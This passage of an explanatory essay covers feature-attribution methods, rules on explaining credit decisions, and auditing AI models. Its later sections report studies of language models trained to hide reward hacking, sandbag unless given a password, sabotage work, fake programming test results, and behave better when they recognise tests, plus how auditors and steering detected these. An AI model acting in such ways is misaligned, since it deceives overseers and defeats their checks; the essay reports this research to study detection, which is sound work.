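- For gene discovery, they took real gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40, because it shares credit among related genes, including ones that the model ignores.

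*Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that researchers still disagree about which version to prefer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the usual version for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland defend the conditional version for risk management. But the medical example shows that neither version reliably identifies the features associated with the outcome.

The reply is right about what the scores mean. A model can use sex as an input without sex being related to the disease, and a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which inputs the model uses. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that developers, doctors and regulators have different questions. The methods that did best in the simulations also reveal little about individual decisions. Their maps for a single image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image itself.

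The statistical association property also excludes features that matter only in combination. Suppose two gene variants are each present in half of the population, independently of each other, and a disease occurs when exactly one of them is present. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, so a method with the property would have to mark both as unimportant, although together they determine the disease. Haufe and colleagues themselves give complex interactions between genes as an example of what scientists hope explanations will find. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that interactions need further work.

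An association also doesn't show that a feature belongs to the mechanism. For example, the markers on the X-rays were strongly associated with COVID-19 in the training data. A scientist therefore has to find out what role a highlighted feature plays. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that attributions alone can't distinguish a watermark that a model uses as a shortcut from one it uses to cancel noise. Testing the model on images without the watermark can help, because a model that relied on the shortcut should do worse, while one that was cancelling noise may do just as well.

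### Ruling out chance

Statisticians would also ask whether a highlighted feature could be due to chance before treating it as a finding. The risk grows with the number of features. Suppose a biologist tests 1,000 genes at the usual 5 per cent threshold, 40 of them matter, and the test detects 80 per cent of those 40. On average, the test will pick out 32 genes that matter and 48 that don't, so most of its discoveries will be false. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 per cent here. Other corrections limit the expected share of discoveries that are false, which allows the test to detect more of the genes that matter.

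*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls multiple testing a central problem for automated research, because an AI system can examine millions of variables and subgroups. The correction for multiple testing must cover every analysis the system tried, including unreported ones. The dead salmon study similarly argues for treating explanations as statistical estimates.

The margin of error also has to cover more than sampling error. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* includes measurement error and the choices of model and data preparation in it. Retraining can change a model's attributions with little effect on its accuracy, as *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* notes for models that predict gene activity from DNA. A confidence interval from a single trained model would not include this variation.

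A method can give accurate estimates without giving reliable margins of error. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that working with data that have at least as many features as observations has made statisticians more aware of this. Researchers are still developing methods for producing valid intervals. *iLOCO* (2025) introduced a method for interactions between features that works with any model and doesn't assume a particular distribution for the data. Its developers knew of no earlier method for measuring the uncertainty in estimates of these interactions.

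The most direct safeguard is to choose the hypothesis using one dataset and test it on another. A second dataset from the same source can rule out a chance result but not a shared bias, such as the markers on the X-rays, so data collected elsewhere are better.

None of these checks would expose a suppressor. In the medical example, sex would get the same weight in every new sample, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes zero. The scientist would instead have to ask whether the disease is more common in one sex, and could answer that by comparing the rates without using the model.

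### From explanation to experiment

In 2023, Wong and colleagues reported a new structural class of antibiotics they had found with explainable deep learning. They tested 39,312 compounds against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained networks on the results to predict antibacterial activity, and then used the networks to score about 12 million more molecules.

To explain the promising scores, a search algorithm then looked within each high-scoring molecule for a smaller part that also had high predicted activity. Molecules that shared such a part formed a possible class. This turned a long list of individual predictions into a hypothesis about which chemical structure mattered.

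Only experiments could show that the compounds worked. Two compounds with the same highlighted structure were active against the bacteria in the laboratory and in mice. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* (2026) reports that the class acts selectively against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA.

These results are more direct evidence that the drugs work than that the explanation is correct. Both compounds already had high predicted activity, so they were more likely than most to work even if the highlighted structure was irrelevant. To show that the structure is responsible, researchers would have to compare similar molecules with and without it. They would also have to compare the success rate with that of compounds chosen by predicted activity alone to show that the explanation sped up the search.

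Such a comparison matters because a model's predictions can lead to antibiotics without any explanation. The same review describes the antibiotic halicin, which Stokes and colleagues had found earlier with a black-box model. In 2025, *Pre-trained molecular representations enable antimicrobial discovery* reported on three drugs designed for human targets that a model predicted would stop *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing. Laboratory tests confirmed the predictions.

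Explanations have a clearer role when the hypothesis is about a mechanism, because a list of predicted outcomes doesn't describe how they come about. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* intervened on SAE features in models trained on the gene activity of individual cells. The effects inside the models were reproducible, with a correlation of at least 0.97. The study found 1,142 pairs of biological domains whose relationship was consistent across models, and it presents these relationships as predictions for future laboratory tests.

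Agreement between models makes these pairs better candidates than pairs found in only one model, but the models could have learned the same bias from similar data. The study also warns that researchers who select features with known biological labels will overestimate how much of the model makes biological sense, and it recommends also reporting results for randomly chosen features. Similarly, a laboratory test of the 1,142 pairs would be more informative if it included randomly chosen pairs, because the share of pairs confirmed means little without that baseline.

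## What do courts and regulators require of an explanation?

Rejected loan applicants usually have to rely on what the lender says because they can't test the explanation with an experiment, as a scientist could, so some laws give people a right to reasons. Other rules describe how well companies should understand the models they use. Few of these rules name faithfulness or stability, so the table shows what their wording implies for each standard and whether the recipient must be able to understand the explanation.

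| Rule | Accurate? | Complete? | Stable? | Understandable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes | Which personal data counted, and how | Not mentioned | Yes, to the person affected |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, for a system's instructions | Yes, for a system's instructions | Not mentioned | Yes, to the organisation using the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Implied | Main elements of the decision | Not mentioned | Yes, to the person affected |
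| US credit law | Yes | Every principal reason | Not mentioned | Specific reasons, but no need to say how or why they counted |
| US guidance on bank models | No set standard | No set standard | No set standard | No set standard |

None of these rules expressly requires a lender's explanation software to give the same reasons if it is run twice for the same decision. Rules that require accurate and complete reasons partly fill this gap, because if two runs name different principal reasons, at least one of the resulting notices is wrong or incomplete.

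### EU data protection law

The leading European case began when an Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated the customer's credit standing as too low. An Austrian court found that the company had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to disclose.

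The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company using automated credit assessment must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that customers can understand which of their personal data it used, and how (press summary, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Telling customers how far different data would have changed the result could be a suitable way to do this. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible.

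The words "actually applied" exclude an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't match the model. It is less clear whether they require an account of the model's internal steps. Networks A and B apply the same loan rule through different steps, so a statement about which data counted and what would have changed the decision is true of both. The CJEU's suggestion about different data implies that such a statement could be enough, although one could read "procedure" more strictly.

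A statement of this kind is also easy to check. Suppose the toy loan model rejects an applicant who has a high income, a past default and no collateral. The lender can run the model again without the default and see that it approves the loan. That one run proves the statement, but the statement is incomplete because collateral would also have led to approval.

If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule denying access to all such information.

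### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, sort these duties into three layers:

- Developers must document a system's design, logic and performance (Article 11 and Annex IV).
- Developers must give the organisations that use the system instructions for interpreting its outputs and overseeing it (Articles 13 and 14).
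- Organisations that use certain high-risk systems in decisions must give the people affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86).

Article 13 requires the instructions to be complete and correct, but those instructions describe the system as a whole. The article doesn't set a standard for explanations of single outputs.

An amending law from 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The date for Article 86 is less certain because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the other duties.

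Companies preparing for these dates have little technical guidance. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and AI. Several complained that the Act doesn't specify what counts as transparent or interpretable, and some feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to comply. One thought SHAP was too technical for most users. Only these eight of 50 candidates expressed interest, so their views may not be typical, but their complaint about the wording is easy to confirm from the Act.

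### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues try to fill this gap by scoring explanation methods for their potential to meet the Act's requirements. A legal expert among them first worked out which properties each provision calls for:

| Property of the explanation | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only features that influence the output | Required | Preferable | Required |
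| Leaves out only irrelevant features | Required | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Required, within reason | Required |
| Changes little for similar inputs | Required | Required | Required |
| Resists deliberate manipulation | Partly required | Required | Required |
| Uses few features | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Gives fine detail | Not required | Not required | Required |

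On this reading, all three layers require stability, although the provisions don't mention it. The inference is reasonable, since an explanation that changes for no good reason is of little use to people, but the sources that Sovrano and colleagues cite for this mapping include no court ruling that confirms it.

They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced the first set of ratings from their guidelines, and the researchers revised every one of them after reviewing the literature. The formula averages the ratings within each of three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), giving less weight to properties that the law only partly requires. It then averages the three groups. These are the results for Article 86, calculated from the published ratings:

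| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Few features | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors, which finds short if-then rules | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, which finds small changes that alter the decision | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

For example, Anchors is rated 1 for stability, which has full weight, and 3 for resistance to manipulation, which has half weight. The weighted average is (1 + 1.5) ÷ 1.5, or about 1.67 out of 5, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.33. Because the lowest rating is 1, a method rated lowest on everything would still score 0.2.

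SHAP ranks first largely because it gets 5 out of 5 on both faithfulness properties. These are the most disputable ratings in the study, given the counterexamples from formal logic in which exact SHAP values rank an irrelevant feature first. If both were 3, SHAP's score would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors. The ranking did not change when Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings.

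DiCE gets the lowest rating for stability because it may suggest different changes each time it runs. But two runs could give different answers that are both correct, since either "no default" or "collateral" would have changed the decision about the rejected applicant. The CJEU suggested this kind of information as a way to meet the GDPR's requirements. Sovrano and colleagues say their scores do not prove legal compliance and are suitable only for comparing the methods they rated.

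### US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to the lender's reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains how this right applies to complex algorithms. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just tell applicants that their score was too low. The regulation's official interpretations require the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbid the lender to leave out any principal reason.

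The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. American law therefore specifies accuracy and completeness more precisely than the GDPR does, but requires less explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical explanations alone don't give credit applicants knowledge they can act on, and objects that companies often treat such explanations as enough to comply with the law.

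Congress required lenders to explain their decisions both to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit. These purposes suggest that "accurate" should cover the ranking of the reasons as well as the reasons themselves.

The CFPB concluded in its circular that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In an endnote, it added that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method such as SHAP produces after the model has made its decision, approximate the model. Lenders must be able to validate these approximations, which the CFPB said might not be possible for models that are hard to interpret. It did not specify a test or an acceptable error.

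### What has changed since the circular

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents, including a related one from 2023 on the sample forms that lenders use for these notices. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives the same three reasons for all the withdrawals, none of which concerns the accuracy of post-hoc explanations. The CFPB now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back its enforcement, and it does not think that anyone's reliance on the guidance justifies keeping it.

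The CFPB said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, still lists both documents as withdrawn. The withdrawals removed an official statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, so a lender that relies on an unchecked SHAP ranking risks breaching that duty.

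The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three core changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons:

- The regulation no longer treats a lending practice as discriminatory only because it has worse effects on a protected group.
- The ban on discouraging people from applying for credit is narrower.
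- For-profit lenders face new restrictions on special credit programmes.

The first change affects what an explanation can contribute to a discrimination case. Neutral criteria still break the amended rule if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people. An explanation might show that a model relies on a proxy, such as the applicant's address, but it can't show what the lender intended.

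According to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the amended rule's effective date is 21 July 2026, and state laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans secured by homes, are unchanged. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued over the three changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, an announcement from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

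### US guidance on bank models

Bank supervisors are concerned instead with whether a bank understands its models well enough to avoid losses and bad decisions. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaced SR 11-7, which had been in place for fifteen years.

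The guidance describes how a bank can check that a model's design is sound. The bank may be able to evaluate the theory behind some models, but for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore use methods such as SHAP when validating models that no theory explains. But the guidance doesn't describe how to validate the interpretability measure itself, so a bank could include saliency maps or SHAP charts in its records without testing them on a randomised model.

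Other parts of the guidance could lead to such tests. The regulators recommend "effective challenge", in which independent experts critically examine a model and have enough authority to force changes. They also recommend comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, which can reveal bad predictions but not wrong explanations of good ones.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing, though banks should still decide on suitable controls for them. It therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads the applicants' letters. The duty to give reasons, however, applies to every credit decision, whatever technology the lender uses.

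The guidance isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### Trading explainability for performance

Regulators elsewhere disagree about how well a company must understand a model, particularly one it buys from another company. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates requires firms to treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if they don't fully understand it. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that firms may have to validate such a model using the best information available. In a 2024 British survey, half of the responding financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

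These comparisons come from *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which helps financial supervisors around the world. The paper, which presents its authors' own views, lists five limitations of explanation methods: explanations can be inaccurate, unstable, misleading or wrong for a wider population, and there is no accepted way to measure whether they are correct.

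An example from international guidance for insurers shows how easily an explanation can mislead. A customer might be told that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium. That percentage depends on the reference point, as the toy loan applicant's scores do, but the customer could mistake it for a fact about themselves.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that the existing rules call for the most explanation of the models that are hardest to explain. Supervisors ask for closer scrutiny of riskier models, and being hard to explain makes a model riskier.

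Their solution is to let regulators trade some explainability for better performance. Developers would first have to justify using a complex model by showing how much better it does than simpler ones in a range of conditions. If it is "unambiguously and significantly better", the regulator could allow it even though it doesn't fully meet the standard for explanations. This waiver would be available only if the model falls slightly short, and the regulator would take account of how risky the use is. The bank would also need safeguards, such as:

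- frequent tests, including by third parties, of whether the model's outputs stay consistent
- stronger data management and human oversight
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations
- readiness to stop using the model quickly if serious flaws appear.

Regulators could allow banks to use complex models to calculate their required capital only for certain risks. They could also set a stricter floor to limit how far a model can lower the requirement.

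These safeguards limit the damage a poorly understood model can do, which may be enough when the main risk is a loss to the bank. But they don't replace the reasons a lender owes an applicant. A model can produce consistent outputs under constant supervision and still reject someone because of a mistake in their file. The proposal therefore suits a bank's internal models better than its lending decisions, unless lawmakers also change the duty to give reasons.

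The premise that complex models perform better also needs checking in each case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge a Canadian report which found that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) also questions the idea of a simple trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The finance professionals interviewed for it treated accuracy and compliance as fixed requirements, and ease of understanding determined whether they could use and defend a system. The interviews were not meant to represent the whole industry.

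### Can current methods satisfy the rules?

In their 2026 paper *Position*, Guo, Wu and Yiu argue on technical grounds that current methods can't meet the explainability requirements for financial systems based on large language models. They examined six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater".

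Computing SHAP exactly is infeasible if every word fragment in a text counts as a feature. LIME's rankings vary significantly between runs on the same input. A language model's account of its own reasoning often omits what influenced it. In controlled experiments, only 1 of 426 biased outputs mentioned the feature that had biased it. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

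The third argument is the most serious, because lenders may be tempted to copy the model's own explanation into a notice. A notice that gives a fluent reason but omits the real one would violate the American requirement for accuracy. The argument about SHAP is weaker, since none of the rules discussed here requires exact Shapley values. A lender could treat whole facts, rather than word fragments, as features, which makes the calculation much smaller, or estimate the scores from a sample and test the result.

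Guo and colleagues consider six counterarguments, including hybrid architectures and outcome-based regulation. In a hybrid system, a language model might extract facts such as income from an application and pass them to a simple model that makes the decision. The lender could then accurately explain the decision, but not an error in extracting the facts. If the language model misread a payslip as showing a low income, the lender's notice would list low income as the reason, and the applicant could at least dispute the figure.

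Under outcome-based regulation, supervisors would judge a system by its results, such as its error rate and how it treats different groups. This avoids the difficulties of explaining a language model and may protect borrowers as a group. But good overall results don't help an individual applicant find out that the lender's record of a past default is wrong.

A lender can also follow the CJEU's suggestion by changing one fact in an application and running the language model again. It may need to repeat the test many times, because these models can give different outputs for the same input. Suppose the model approves an application in 10 per cent of runs with a past default and in 90 per cent without it. The lender can then say that the default greatly reduced the chance of approval. That statement about the decision is specific and testable, although it doesn't explain how the model works.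 Guo and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about credit notices, at least where the application consists of a manageable number of separate facts.

### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that when the law requires a lender to explain a decision, the lender often does not want to give a correct explanation. The lender may want to avoid complaints and lawsuits, while the applicant wants grounds to challenge the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise the paper's objections to post-hoc methods: the explanations are ambiguous, open to manipulation and unable to provide unique, truthful reasons.

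People who produce explanations can manipulate them. But the argument from opposed interests holds even if the lender falsifies nothing, as long as several explanations are technically defensible and the lender may choose between them.

The applicant with a high income, a past default and no collateral is an example. Suppose the lender explains the rejection by calculating exact Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Two approved profiles are available, and each differs from the applicant in only one feature:

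| Reference point | Income | Past default | No collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant with high income, no default and no collateral | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Approved applicant with high income, a past default and collateral | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average applicant | 5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |

The only reason for the rejection is the default under the first profile and the lack of collateral under the second. If the lender suspects that its record of the default is unreliable, it can choose the second profile and produce an explanation whose numbers are all correct but which gives the applicant no reason to check the record.

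The American ban on leaving out a principal reason should prevent this, since the default and the lack of collateral contributed equally in the comparison with the average applicant. But the applicant sees only the notice and can't tell that the lender had a choice, so a rule that requires accuracy is hard to enforce unless someone other than the lender can examine the model.

Regulators could reduce the lender's freedom by prescribing the method and the reference point in advance. They could also require the lender to report every change to a single input that would have reversed the decision, which in this example would reveal both reasons. That list could be long for a model with many inputs, and it would miss cases where only a combination of changes would reverse the decision. Alternatively, a supervisory authority could query the model directly. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets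 already requires companies to give protected information to an authority or a court, although its purpose is to decide what the customer may see.

The argument has less force inside a bank, where the people who validate a model generally want to find its faults. But the Federal Reserve and the other regulators warn in their guidance that a model's developers and validators can have conflicting incentives.

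## When is a method without a proof good enough to act on?

A lender has legal duties to meet, but most people who act on explanations of AI models have no such rule. A developer deciding whether to release a model, for example, usually has heuristic evidence about its internals and no proof. Whether that evidence is good enough depends on the method's error rates, how common the problem is, and how serious a mistake would be.

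### What a flag or a clean result is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of models with a certain hidden flaw and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. If 1 per cent of models have the flaw, 10,000 models give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

A flag is right in 90 of 585 cases, about 15 per cent, so it justifies inspecting the model more closely but not concluding that it is flawed. A clean result is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, mostly because the flaw is so rare that declaring every model sound without checking would be right 99 per cent of the time.

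The clean result lowers the probability that the model is flawed from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Whether that is low enough to justify release depends on the costs. Suppose that holding back a model costs £1 million and prevents any harm it would have done. If a flawed model would do £500 million of damage, the expected loss from releasing an untested one is £5 million, so the developer should hold it back. After a clean result the expected loss falls to about £530,000, and release makes sense. But if a flawed model would do £10 billion of damage, the expected loss after a clean result is still over £10 million, and the same evidence is too weak to justify release.

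A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would also flag 81 of the 90 flawed models and about 25 of the 495 sound ones that the first flagged, so about 77 per cent of the models flagged by both would be flawed. The second flag adds little if both detectors make mistakes on the same models.

These calculations assume that the error rates hold for the models being examined. Suppose researchers measured the 90 per cent detection rate on models that show their flaw openly, but the detector catches only half of those that conceal it. For models that conceal their flaws, the risk after a clean result is about 0.5 per cent, five times as high as the developer believes. The 1 per cent base rate is even harder to establish, because nobody knows how many commercial models have hidden flaws.

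### Blind audits

Researchers can measure a catch rate with a blind audit, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

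People can take part in such an audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that investigated the same model. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. The developers had also used this model while improving the agents, so the agents may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

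In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by letting a red team try to fool the auditors. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during tests. The red team trained five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

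The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three sound models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, while random guessing would typically get two or three. The probes detected deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but habits such as the double negatives also triggered them.

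Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so it couldn't reliably show which ones were. But a developer who only wants to measure a model's real ability doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a precaution. They warn that models trained to sandbag until given a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

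Auditors did better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and added two benign models. An automated agent tested all five in conversation, and a researcher with two hours to review the results identified every model correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because thousands of other transcripts obscured the incriminating ones.

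This audit used the models' actions and writing, including their written reasoning, but not their activations. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect.

Catching three saboteurs out of three is also weak evidence of the catch rate. A method that catches 37 per cent of saboteurs would catch all three about 5 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 90 per cent, an auditor would have to catch 29 in a row.

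### Do tools that look inside the model help?

*AuditBench* has enough models to compare tools. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, using example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours, again in two ways.

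An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. These are some of the overall results:

| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
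| Many generated openings for the model's own answers | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Five tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

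In one case, the agent used an SAE to find features about AI governance, and then discovered that the model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it, but in 15 of 16 with either of two prompting tools.

A tool can also supply the right evidence without improving the conclusion. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE found features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

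The percentages in the table are the rates at which agents caught planted behaviours. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often an agent would wrongly report one in a model without any.

### Is it enough to beat simpler methods?

Comparisons of this kind suit the approach that Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) defend in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team gave up on the near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and now tests its work on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress on a real safety problem. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probes, and designing new ones only after those fail.

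The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and mainly measured how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

Their main example of success comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers found a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8 per cent. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's new approach, Nanda (2025) emphasised that this simple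 technique had worked better than more complex ones.

The finding was a good reason to stop treating the 0 per cent as evidence of good behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the true rate is 8 per cent, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness. Steering can also create the behaviour it seems to reveal. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. A rate measured under steering therefore needs to be compared with the rate under random changes of the same size.

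Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, take a similar position. They would judge interpretability by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions outside the field and whether anyone has validated those findings, though they don't want to discourage exploratory research. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work around its uses. That objection is about which research to fund, and it gives a developer no reason to trust a method that has failed practical tests.

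A stronger objection is that success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real problem. Joshi and colleagues blame the failure of SAE-based classifiers on training data that did not determine which features should generalise. A proxy task can have the same fault. For example, if *AuditBench* had contained only models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, its results would have suggested that tools for reading activations generally help.

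Beating simpler methods is therefore a good standard for tools that suggest leads or interventions, because someone can check the result, but a poor one for deciding that a model has no hidden goal, which nobody can check directly. Nanda seems to agree, as he said in an interview with Wiblin that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

### The medical precedent

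Medicine offers a precedent for acting before anyone knows the mechanism. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because controlled trials showed that it prevents relapses, although researchers still debate how it works.

Those trials tested a treatment, not an explanation. The closest parallel in AI is an intervention with a measurable effect, such as the training that restored the sandbagging models' performance. The precedent doesn't support acting on a plausible explanation that nobody has tested, which has harmed patients in the past. Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart attack survivors because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. In the late 1980s, a large American trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo and found that more patients died on the drugs.

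Even for interventions, the parallel with drug trials is imperfect. Future patients usually resemble those in the trial, but developers often replace their models, and a new training method can make tools that used to work fail. Sonnet 4.5 also behaved better because it was being tested, which doesn't happen with a disease. Trials are bad at detecting rare harms, so regulators keep monitoring a drug after they approve it and can withdraw it. Withdrawing an AI system after it fails is too late if a single failure could be catastrophic.

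### One layer among several

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat mechanistic interpretability as one safety method among many. They consider false confidence its most insidious risk. Suppose researchers examine 30 per cent of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception. If they were certain to recognise such a circuit, and it was equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, an initial 1 per cent chance that the model contains one falls only to 0.7 per cent.

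Barez and colleagues therefore want reports to state what the researchers examined. For example, a report could say that there was no deception circuit among the components and connections with the highest 10 per cent of attribution scores. They also warn that careful explanations can turn out to be incomplete. For example, two research teams proposed different accounts of how small networks learn group operations, a topic in algebra, and a third team found both incomplete in 2025.

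Layering methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. In the sandbagging audit, the red team's planted habits misled the people reading transcripts and set off the probes, so the two methods shared a weakness. Steering Sonnet 4.5 is a better example, because it addressed a known weakness of the behavioural tests.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can understand directly, not on explanations of models they can't understand. The toy loan rule is such a model. It is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) lists several other designs that are interpretable by construction. This approach is most practical for decisions with a few meaningful inputs, such as credit scoring, and much harder for language models.

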